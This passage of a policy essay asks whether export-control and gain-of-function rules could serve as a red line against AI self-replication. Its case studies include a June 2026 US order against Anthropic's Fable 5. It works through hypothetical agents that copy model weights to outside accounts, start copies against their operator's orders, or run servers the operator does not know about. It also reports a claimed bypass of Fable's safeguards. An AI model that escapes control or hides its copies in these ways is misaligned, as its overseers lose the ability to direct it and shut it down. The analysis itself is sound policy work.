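Some disputed that the entry reached this far. The campaign group Privacy International, in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), argued that the controls did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits. BIS took a similar position, because an exploit is itself intrusion software, which the list did not control. Bratus replied that researchers exchange much more than samples, since they also explain how an attack works and how to produce others like it, and that these explanations are hard to distinguish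 from controlled "technology". He seems to have been right, because the eventual fix explicitly exempted this kind of exchange.

There was also some evidence of harm in practice. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys newly found flaws from researchers, cancelled its Pwn2Own hacking contest at a conference in Japan, citing the difficulty of getting licences quickly enough in Wassenaar countries, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*. This is a single case, but it resulted from the 2013 entry as other countries had adopted it, not from the stricter American draft.

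### How negotiators repaired it

BIS received almost 300 comments (Federal Register, 2022). Commenters mainly complained that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple research. The United States dropped its draft and returned to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text.

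In December 2017, the group published three changes. It changed the vague wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which fits an attacker's control panel better than an analyst's sandbox. It excluded products limited to basic software updates. It also excluded technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to those who can fix it) or "cyber incident response" (dealing with an attack).

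The first two changes describe products more precisely, but the last one exempts know-how based on why it is sent. As BIS explained in *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), know-how that needs a licence in other circumstances is not controlled when somebody sends it for one of these purposes, even if the file is identical.

The United States finally adopted the entries in an interim rule of October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The rule also created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters ship most of the listed items to most countries without applying for a licence. Whether ACE applies depends mainly on who receives the item and what they will do with it, according to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*. The table compares the main exemptions and limits from the whole episode.

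| Exemption or limit | Year | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Debuggers and reverse-engineering tools are exempt | 2013 | Type of product |
| Software for tracking or recovering equipment is exempt | 2013 | Purpose, and who is meant to install it |
| Products limited to basic updates are exempt | 2017 | Function of the product |
| Know-how shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack is exempt | 2017 | Purpose and, for disclosure, recipient |
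| ACE favours banks, insurers, hospitals and foreign subsidiaries of US companies | 2021 | Recipient |
| ACE mostly excludes government users in listed countries | 2021 | Recipient |
| ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, of a planned unauthorised intrusion | 2021 | End use, and the exporter's knowledge |

The last row comes closest to what a replication red line would need. It applies when the item will affect information or systems "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". After eight years of work on technical wording, the drafters still needed a condition about permission to distinguish a penetration test from an illegal intrusion.

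These conditions made the rule much less burdensome. BIS counted 980 shipments in 2020 under existing entries that the rule affected, and only 120 of them, about 12%, went to countries where ACE would not apply. BIS had no comparable data for the new intrusion-software entries. The 2021 rule also drew far fewer public comments, only 12.

But the exporter now has to find out things it can't learn by measuring the item. One company complained that it would have to check whether freelance bug hunters had links to a government before talking to them. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement, arguing that it applied to few enough cases to be worth the trouble.

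When a legal category depends on a product's features, someone can usually escape it by changing those features. Tools with encryption functions fell under a different entry with its own licence exception, so an exporter could have avoided ACE's ban on unauthorised use by adding encryption to a hacking tool. BIS closed this loophole in 2022 by copying the ban into the encryption exception.

### Compute thresholds

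AI law's closest equivalent to the valve's 5 mm is a threshold for training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers). California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10²⁶.

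Some proposals also use the company's size as a criterion. According to Quartz, Anthropic proposed a US law in June 2026 that would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if they have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models, have an independent evaluator review the results and protect their model weights. The government could block a release that posed a catastrophic risk, and loss of control is one of the four kinds of risk in the plan. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names five companies that would probably qualify: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta.

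A threshold like this is cheap to check. The developer knows how much computing it paid for, and outsiders can make a rough estimate. For a model that uses all its parameters at every step, a common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

Compute is a poor proxy for the ability to replicate, though. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's flagship models, in the Palisade runs that the models didn't refuse, and it needed only a single graphics processor, as Air and colleagues point out. By the formula, a model with 27 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations only after training on about 62 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its earlier Qwen3 family, which would put a model of that size at roughly 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations,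 a little over half the threshold. So Qwen3.6-27B probably falls below the EU's threshold.

However, larger models may well keep a big advantage on targets with better defences than Palisade's. Compute thresholds were also meant to pick out models that deserve closer study, not to predict one particular skill. A rough number may be good enough for that, provided somebody keeps it current. The AI Act allows the European Commission to change its threshold without new legislation.

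### The US control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States added model weights to its control list. The new entry, 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger rule on AI chips. The entry would have been the first US export control on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and only if their developers had not published the weights ("closed-weight" models), a limit that also appears in the rule's Federal Register abstract.

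The control never came into practical use. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department had only started the process, although people often describe the rule as rescinded. As of May 2026, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced. BIS sent a draft rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

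Even with full enforcement, the entry would have been poorly suited to escapes, because export law mostly regulates what crosses a border or reaches a foreign national. A company that backed up its weights in its own data centre abroad would have needed an export licence or an exception, but an agent that copied the same weights to a stranger's account in the next town might not have exported anything. The drafters were concerned about foreign governments and companies getting hold of American models. They also went beyond technical features where those weren't enough. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes how the rule presumed that some cloud-computing services for Chinese AI developers would lead to an unauthorised export of a listed model.

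### Capability thresholds for replication

A threshold can also be based directly on replication ability. This should avoid the trouble with compute, since a model would count if it replicates well, whatever its size. AI companies have written such thresholds into their safety policies and then backed away from them.

Anthropic's policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, according to Air and colleagues. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" instead. A model that reached it would prompt more evaluation and faster work on safeguards, but Anthropic no longer considered the ability alone enough to require ASL-3. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

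OpenAI made a similar change in the 2025 second version of its Preparedness Framework. It moved replication from its "tracked" capabilities, which can delay a release, to a research category that can't. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either too sudden or too permanent to repair. The research category covers capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet those conditions.

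There is a reasonable case for both decisions, because replication overlaps so much with system administration that a strict threshold would eventually delay nearly every useful agent. But the timing is uncomfortable, because Anthropic dropped its threshold in the same year that one of its models did best on Palisade's test and the company warned about self-replicating models. OpenAI's conditions also look easier to meet than they did in 2025, since researchers can now measure replication from end to end and an escape is hard to reverse.

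A company that drops a threshold can still guard against a model escaping by forbidding unauthorised copying and monitoring for it. These thresholds only determined which safeguards a developer needed before releasing a model, and could not identify which of the model's copies were illegitimate.

### When a list works

Control lists give people certainty, since a numerical entry is a rule in Kaplow's sense. An independent laboratory can also check items cheaply. A US regulation on chip exports to China, which the Federal Register (2026) published in January, requires third-party tests in the United States to verify each product's performance specifications. It also requires the recipient to show that its security procedures are adequate, which no test of the chip could establish.

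The numbers that provide that certainty go out of date. Wassenaar members meet once a year to agree on changes, and any member can block a proposal. The American version of the 2013 agreement on intrusion software took effect more than eight years later. By comparison, Anthropic's models went from rarely succeeding on the Palisade test to usually succeeding in nine months.

Overreach is a deeper problem because faster updates would not fix it. The valve entry works because few harmless valves have the listed combination of features. The intrusion-software entry failed at first because attackers and defenders need the same features. Negotiators could narrow the wording only so far before they had to ask about purpose. Copying a model is a more extreme case because a backup and an escape can involve the same file, so no feature of the file distinguishes them.

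Some overreach is tolerable in export control because listing an item doesn't ban it. The exporter must apply to an official, who can consider the buyer and the purpose and then grant a licence. A red line, as its supporters describe it, has no such review, so every harmless item on the list would be forbidden. A list could still serve as the first half of a red line by identifying the items whose copying matters, such as the unreleased weights of models above some level of ability. A second test would then be needed to determine which copies are forbidden.

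### Three of the test cases

In the scaling case, a list applies in the same way to one copy as to twenty-one, since they are all the same model. If the model is above a threshold, its developer must provide certain safeguards however busy the service is. The software that adds the copies is general-purpose, so a "specially designed" test would exclude it from control. A list therefore correctly places no restriction on the scaling, but it would also place none on an agent that started twenty copies against its operator's orders.

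A plain ban on moving listed weights would also block the engineer's backup. An exemption for transfers within the same business, like the one ACE uses for foreign subsidiaries of US companies, would allow the backup while still forbidding the outside copy. Because this exemption depends on who receives the weights, somebody has to verify that the second data centre belongs to the company.

A control list barely covers the public-weights case. The 2025 control covered only closed-weight models, and BIS treats published software as outside its export rules. Adding public models to the list would make little sense, because it would make everyone who downloads one a suspect while the weights stayed just as available. If anything in this case deserves a rule, it is how the agent set the model up, which a description of the model can't capture.

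## Controls that depend on end use and end user

Control lists cannot include everything that a weapons programme might buy, so export law also has catch-all controls. These require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that it is going to a prohibited end use or end user, or if the authorities have told the exporter that it may be. The end user is the person or organisation that ends up with the item, and the end use is what they will do with it. An ordinary pump usually needs no licence when a dairy orders it, but it does if the exporter knows that the dairy will pass it on to a chemical weapons plant.

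Catch-all controls seem a better model for AI copying than technical lists, because a backup and an escape differ in who ends up in charge of the copy. But a catch-all control only works if someone knows where the item is going and why before it moves.

### How a catch-all works

The American catch-alls are in part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. They cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, military uses in some countries, and certain supercomputers and chip factories. BIS says an exporter must check the item against the control list and also decide whether each of these prohibitions applies to the planned shipment.

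The US rule on military intelligence is an example of these controls, and the government later used it against an AI company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a licence for any item under BIS's jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter has "knowledge" that the item is even partly for a military-intelligence use in a listed country. It also requires one if the item is for a listed country's military intelligence services. The listed countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement is close to a ban.

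BIS can also require a licence from an exporter that is unaware of any risk, by informing it that specific exports pose an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use or of diversion to someone other than the declared recipient. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, and even shipments already on their way have to stop. Before 2026, the Commerce Department sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters are private, and public restrictions often follow them.

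Regulation 2021/821 (European Union, 2021) contains the EU's catch-all controls. Article 3 requires a licence to export anything on the EU's control list, and Articles 4, 5, 9 and 10 can require one for unlisted items. Article 4 covers unlisted items for use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods. The exporter's duty under Article 4 depends on how much it knows about the intended use.

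| What the exporter has | What follows under Article 4 |
|---|---|
| Notice from its national authority that the items are or may be for such a use | It needs a licence |
| Its own awareness that the items are for such a use | It must tell the authority, which decides whether a licence is necessary |
| Grounds for suspecting such a use | It needs a licence only if its country has passed a law to that effect |

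Article 5 applies the same three levels to unlisted surveillance technology that might be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Article 9 lets a member state restrict other unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Article 10 extends one member state's list to exporters in another, but only after those exporters' own authority has told them of a worrying use.

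An American exporter that knows of a prohibited use must apply for a licence or drop the sale, while a European exporter must report what it knows and let officials decide. The European duty would probably suit AI agents better, because an agent that noticed something odd about a request to copy a model could report it and wait for a decision without having to judge the case itself.

### What counts as knowing

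The American definition of "knowledge" includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS infers this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. The wording dates from 1996, and American anti-bribery law had used the same test since 1988, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement. In a 2004 Federal Register notice, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which the current definition does not include. That standard would presumably have covered exporters who missed what a sensible person would have noticed.

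The definition doesn't say how high a "high probability" is, and the test applies to one transaction at a time. This makes a big difference to companies that handle many transactions. Suppose a cloud provider rents 5,000 servers to agents, and each rental independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up with a runaway copy on it. The chance of at least one runaway copy is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

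A provider can be almost certain that one of its servers will host a runaway copy and still lack knowledge, in the legal sense, about any particular server.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* lists warning signs for exporters. A company may generally rely on what its customer tells it, and has a duty to investigate only if it sees a red flag. Examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who offers cash for something very expensive, and a customer who turns down the installation and training that buyers normally want. If the company can't find an innocent explanation, it should refrain from the sale or take the facts to BIS. If it goes ahead anyway, it may be held to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

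The guidance also warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to keep customers from mentioning what the product is for. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's, even if no manager knew.

BIS has added red flags for advanced chips and AI. One concerns orders where the ultimate owner or user is uncertain, such as an order for factory equipment from a distributor that has no factory. Another concerns cloud companies that help foreign customers train models powerful enough to fall under the unenforced 2025 control on model weights.

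### How often the declared end use fails

Catch-alls depend heavily on what buyers say, and some buyers lie. The best recent evidence on how often they lie concerns Russia. From February 2022, BIS denied licences for sensitive dual-use goods going to Russia and Belarus, so the main remaining risk was that buyers in other countries would pass the goods on. BIS officers visited foreign buyers to check whether the items were where they should be. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) counted 676 such checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

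| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 (82%) | 2 (1%) | 29 (17%) | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 (80%) | 36 (7%) | 65 (13%) | 502 |
| Both years | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

"Unfavourable" means that the officer found signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation. "Unverified" means that the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate, the business couldn't be found, or nobody could say what had happened to the item. So between 6% and 20% of these declarations failed, depending on how many of the unverified cases involved a violation.

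These rates don't apply to exports in general. Officials were supposed to pick risky shipments, which should raise the failure rate, but they picked them so inconsistently that they may have missed the worst ones. One specialist searched the past 12 months of transactions, while another went back five years. None of them did a risk assessment, and they worked through millions of shipping records largely by hand in spreadsheets. A favourable rating also applies only to the day of the visit.

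The State Department's checks on arms exports had a 30% unfavourable rate in fiscal year 2022, according to WTTL. The department counts a check as unfavourable if the foreign party didn't respond, whereas BIS would call it unverified, so BIS's combined figure of 20% is the closer comparison.

Large schemes can involve the exporter as well as the buyer. According to the *Annual Report to Congress* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Punishment is slow, with a case generally taking four or five years. BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases it opened about exports to Russia or Belarus during the period of the audit.

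An inspector would learn much less about model weights from checks like these. If the inspector finds a server where the buyer said it would be, nobody else has that server. Finding a weights file in the right place shows almost nothing about who else has the weights, because copying a file leaves the original where it was.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, the US government used an "is informed" letter to control access to AI models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June as a public version of Mythos, a model it had held back because of its hacking abilities, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fable 5 had safeguards meant to block hacking tasks.

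Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). In these regulations, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation from outside it. The term included some of Anthropic's own employees.

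The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night because it could not separate users by nationality at short notice. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to recalling a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get round Fable's safeguards, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He compared what the bypass made possible to an operable cyberweapon.

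Anthropic replied that the bypass was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. The same dual-use problem made the intrusion-software entry hard to write.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter, and said that the law didn't require them to.

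On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the order, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases models, and to disclose malicious use. Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back.

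### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the provision of the military-intelligence rule that lets BIS inform a company of an unacceptable risk. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the Act requires for its use.

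Both powers apply to exports, and Anthropic probably wasn't exporting anything. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sends a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's computers. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and companies have relied on them since. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the controls did not already cover it.

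Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one answer Commerce could give, based on distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. On this view, access gradually transfers the technology to the user. But under the regulations, showing a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why distillation, which is also laborious, should be treated differently.

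Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information necessary for using controlled hacking tools. This argument seems more promising for Commerce, but it would justify blocking those answers rather than the whole model. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably catch those answers, which the two sides disputed.

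This objection would be much weaker if an agent copied a model's weights to a server abroad, because the weights are the technology itself and they would leave the country. EU law is even clearer on this point, since its definition of export includes sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU.

### A worldwide ban from a rule about a few countries

The military-intelligence rule applies only to particular countries and one kind of user. Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person, including a student in Canada or a hospital in Japan. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls the letter's worldwide reach unprecedented.

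There is a practical argument for going that far. A Russian intelligence officer wouldn't sign up under that job title, and could use an account in almost any country. If nobody can tell which users are dangerous, a ban limited to the dangerous ones does very little. Nationality is a poor substitute, though. The letter covered Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards, and didn't cover an American citizen working for a foreign service. (The ordinary rule still would, but only if Anthropic knew.)

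Each step widened the ban. The rule covered military intelligence in a few countries, the letter covered all foreigners, and the shutdown affected everyone, including Americans. A company can apply an end-user control only as narrowly as it can identify its users.

No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada who used Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

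The letter's one real advantage was speed. It took effect within hours, unlike the intrusion-software entry, and a regulator dealing with a model that was copying itself would want a power like that. But Anthropic couldn't have predicted what would trigger the letter, so in Kaplow's terms it faced a standard until the letter arrived and a very strict rule afterwards. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the country still lacks both a standard way to evaluate such risks and remedies proportionate to them.

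### What a copy is for, and who can switch it off

When an agent copies a model, the end use is what the new copy is for, and the end user is whoever can direct the copy and switch it off.

An AI model's end use is hard to establish because a new instruction can change it. A pump installed in a chemical plant stays there until somebody removes it, but a model that translates invoices in the morning can write attack code in the afternoon. A declaration of purpose therefore covers only the first task given to a copy of the model.

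The end user is easier to check than the end use. The person supposedly in charge can send the copy an instruction to see whether it obeys, then try to shut it down. The end user can also change, for example when someone steals a password and takes control, but that usually takes more than a new instruction.

At the moment of copying, the relevant knowledge is scattered:

- The agent has its instructions and the destination address. It may not know who owns the destination, and its explanation of the purpose deserves about as much trust as a customer's.
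- The operator knows why it deployed the agent, but may have no idea that the agent is making a copy.
- The developer can see how customers use a model that runs on its own computers. Anthropic, for example, kept Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. The developer of a public model that runs elsewhere sees nothing.
- The cloud provider knows who is paying and can cut off the machine, but usually doesn't know what the machine is doing.

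Export law attributes employees' combined knowledge to their company. If the same rule applied to agents, an operator would "know" whatever its agents had found out. Operators would then have a good reason to make agents report copying, and they could no longer benefit by not asking. A company with thousands of agents would also be responsible for an enormous amount of information that no human there had read.

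The EU regulation has a further gap because it defines the exporter in an electronic transfer as the person, company or partnership that "decides to transmit" the software. If an agent made that decision, arguably no one meets the definition. A court would probably treat the operator as the exporter, but a red line should make this explicit in advance.

Licences also take time. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. That delay might be tolerable for a transfer of unreleased weights, which is rare and which people can plan. It is unworkable for an agent that adds servers whenever a website gets busy, so the check on ordinary copies would have to be automatic.

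Some of BIS's red flags would work as automatic checks. An agent that rents far more computing power than its job needs is like the bakery that orders lasers in BIS's example. A cloud provider could also look more closely at an account whose real owner it can't identify. Neither sign is proof of wrongdoing, but BIS treats a red flag as a reason to ask questions.

Export control lets a sale go ahead unless something looks wrong, because nearly every sale has a recipient and most recipients are harmless. An escaped copy of an AI agent may have no end user. A red line could therefore reverse the default and forbid an agent to start a copy unless an identified person or organisation can direct it and switch it off. This rule would not require a list of banned users or a guess about the copy's purpose. It would guard against loss of control, but not against misuse by a criminal who keeps firm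 control of a copy.

### Public weights and the outside copy

In the public-weights case, anyone can get the model, so the test depends on who controls the rented server. If the agent rents it through its operator's account, the operator can see the server on the bill and shut it down, so the copy has an end user. If the agent opens its own account, with a password that no human has, the copy fails the test even though the task is harmless.

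In an intermediate case, the agent runs the server on the operator's account but never mentions it, and the server keeps running after the task is finished. The operator could switch it off but doesn't know it exists. Requiring the agent to tell the operator about the server, and to set a date for it to shut down automatically, would solve most of this problem. The cloud provider couldn't be expected to catch it, because it sees only a paying customer.

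The outside copy of the weights fails because the developer can't switch it off. Even if an agent copied the weights to a stranger's account to save them from a fire, the developer couldn't recall them. It isn't enough for the copy to have an end user who can direct it and shut it down, because that person could be a thief. For unreleased weights, the end user has to be the developer or someone the developer has chosen.

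A ban that depended on what the agent knew would also miss some outside copies. Suppose an attacker convinces the agent that an outside account belongs to the developer. The agent isn't aware of a high probability that anything is wrong, but the developer has still lost the weights. The ban should therefore depend on where the weights go, not on what the agent believes. Only the developer can know in advance which accounts are its own, so it can give the agent a list of them and block transfers to anywhere else.

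## Biological research rules that depend on the expected result

An end-user check happens when a copy is about to move, which may leave only seconds to find out who controls the destination. A check could instead happen before an agent starts work, by asking what its deployment is likely to produce. Regulators of risky biological research have relied on a similar question for about twenty years. American officials and their advisers have reworded it every few years, and scientists still complain that they can't tell what it covers.

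### Why biologists could not ban techniques

Gain-of-function research alters an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. Most of it worries nobody. Bacteria that make human insulin have gained a function, for example, and drug companies have used them for decades. The worrying part is a small subset that could make a dangerous microbe more contagious or more deadly. A federal advisory board proposed calling it "gain-of-function research of concern" in 2016, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office.)

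Virologists use the same methods to weaken a virus for a vaccine and to learn how it might start a pandemic. They grow the virus, alter its genes and test what the altered virus can do. Vaccine makers also need virus strains that replicate quickly, so a ban on making viruses grow better would stop some vaccine production.

Lists of dangerous microbes help only partly. American laboratories must register to work with "select agents", a list that includes Ebola and the 1918 flu virus. Health officials told the auditors for GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that they kept the virus that causes COVID-19 off the list because the extra reporting and inspections would have burdened the clinics diagnosing and treating patients. In November 2021 they listed certain laboratory-made hybrids of the virus instead. A list of known threats also can't include a microbe that becomes dangerous only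 because of the experiment. The treaty ban on biological weapons doesn't restrict most of this research, because the ban depends on purpose and most researchers have a peaceful one.

So the drafters based their definitions on expected results. The table shows how each American definition connects the work to a bad result, and whether it covers only listed agents (here, microbes or toxins).

| Year | Source of the definition | Listed agents only? | Required connection to the bad result |
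|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | National Academies committee | No | The experiment would have one of seven effects |
| 2007 | Federal advisory board | No | One can reasonably anticipate results that others could directly misapply |
| 2012 | US government policy | Yes, 15 of them | The work produces, aims for or can be reasonably anticipated to produce one of seven effects |
| 2017 | Health department framework | No | One can reasonably anticipate an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential |
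| 2024 | White House policy | In one of two categories | One can reasonably anticipate a listed outcome |
| 2025 | Executive order | No | The work seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes |
| 2026 | White House policy | No | The work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes |

### From seven effects to an expectation

In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed that experts review seven kinds of "experiments of concern" before anyone carried them out. These were experiments that would:

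- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen more transmissible;
- change which species a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

Every item describes an effect, and a laboratory could produce most of these effects in several ways. But the word "would" is awkward, because nobody knows what an experiment will do until they run it. One of the cases that worried the committee was a 2001 Australian study. Researchers were trying to make mice infertile for pest control and unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that could kill vaccinated mice. Some critics later argued that the researchers should have foreseen this from earlier results.

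In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) made expectation part of its definition of dual-use research of concern. The definition covers research that, based on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. Because the test is based on current understanding, researchers aren't judged in hindsight. The word "directly" excludes basic findings that would need years of further work before they could hurt anyone. The board did not specify how likely a result must be to count as reasonably anticipated.

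The 2012 policy narrowed this for federally funded research. It covered only 15 agents and toxins, and only projects with one of seven effects. The list of effects dropped the Fink report's item on weapons and added making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct agent. A project counted as research of concern only if it also met a version of the 2007 definition that replaced "threat" with "significant threat". Researchers could check a freezer label to see whether they were using a listed agent or toxin, and only those who were had to judge the project's effects and potential for misuse.

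### The ferret experiments

The 2012 policy came out during a dispute over two experiments on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that sometimes infects people but spreads poorly between them. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had each modified the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of humans. The US health department had funded the research. By the time the government asked NSABB for advice in 2011, both groups had finished their experiments and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

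In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing more evidence, it voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full, and by 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do so. The board members all accepted that the research could be misused, but they disagreed about whether the benefits, such as knowing which mutations to watch for in wild birds, justified the risk.

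The Dutch government treated the Rotterdam manuscript as an export. The EU's control list covered H5N1 and the technology for producing listed viruses, so sending the methods to a journal in Washington required a licence unless an exemption applied. EU rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but officials argued that the methods qualified for neither exemption because they were unpublished and the work had a practical aim. Fouchier applied under protest, received the licence in April 2012 and sued. A court in Haarlem agreed with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside two years later on procedural grounds, so whether the methods were exempt remains an open question.

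All of these decisions came too late to affect the experiments. The viruses already existed, so officials could only decide who would read about them. Nobody can recall a published method, just as nobody can recall leaked model weights. Reviewing a project before funding it avoids the problem, but the reviewers then have to predict the result.

### The 2017 framework and the policy that never started

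In autumn 2014 the government paused funding for research it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or better at causing disease. The pause affected 21 projects. It ended in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for reviewing such work before funding it.

The framework covered proposals "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It is "enhanced" if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent. The HHS drafters excluded natural strains, however dangerous. They also had to make exceptions by purpose, for surveillance and vaccine production, much as the Wassenaar negotiators did for people who report software flaws.

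A White House policy of May 2024 combined the separate rules. Category 1 covered a longer list of agents and the familiar kinds of effect. Category 2 covered any pathogen, listed or not, if researchers could reasonably anticipate that their changes would give it enhanced pandemic potential, and required a further review by the funding department. The policy also finally defined "reasonably anticipated" to mean that experts in the field would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excluded results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

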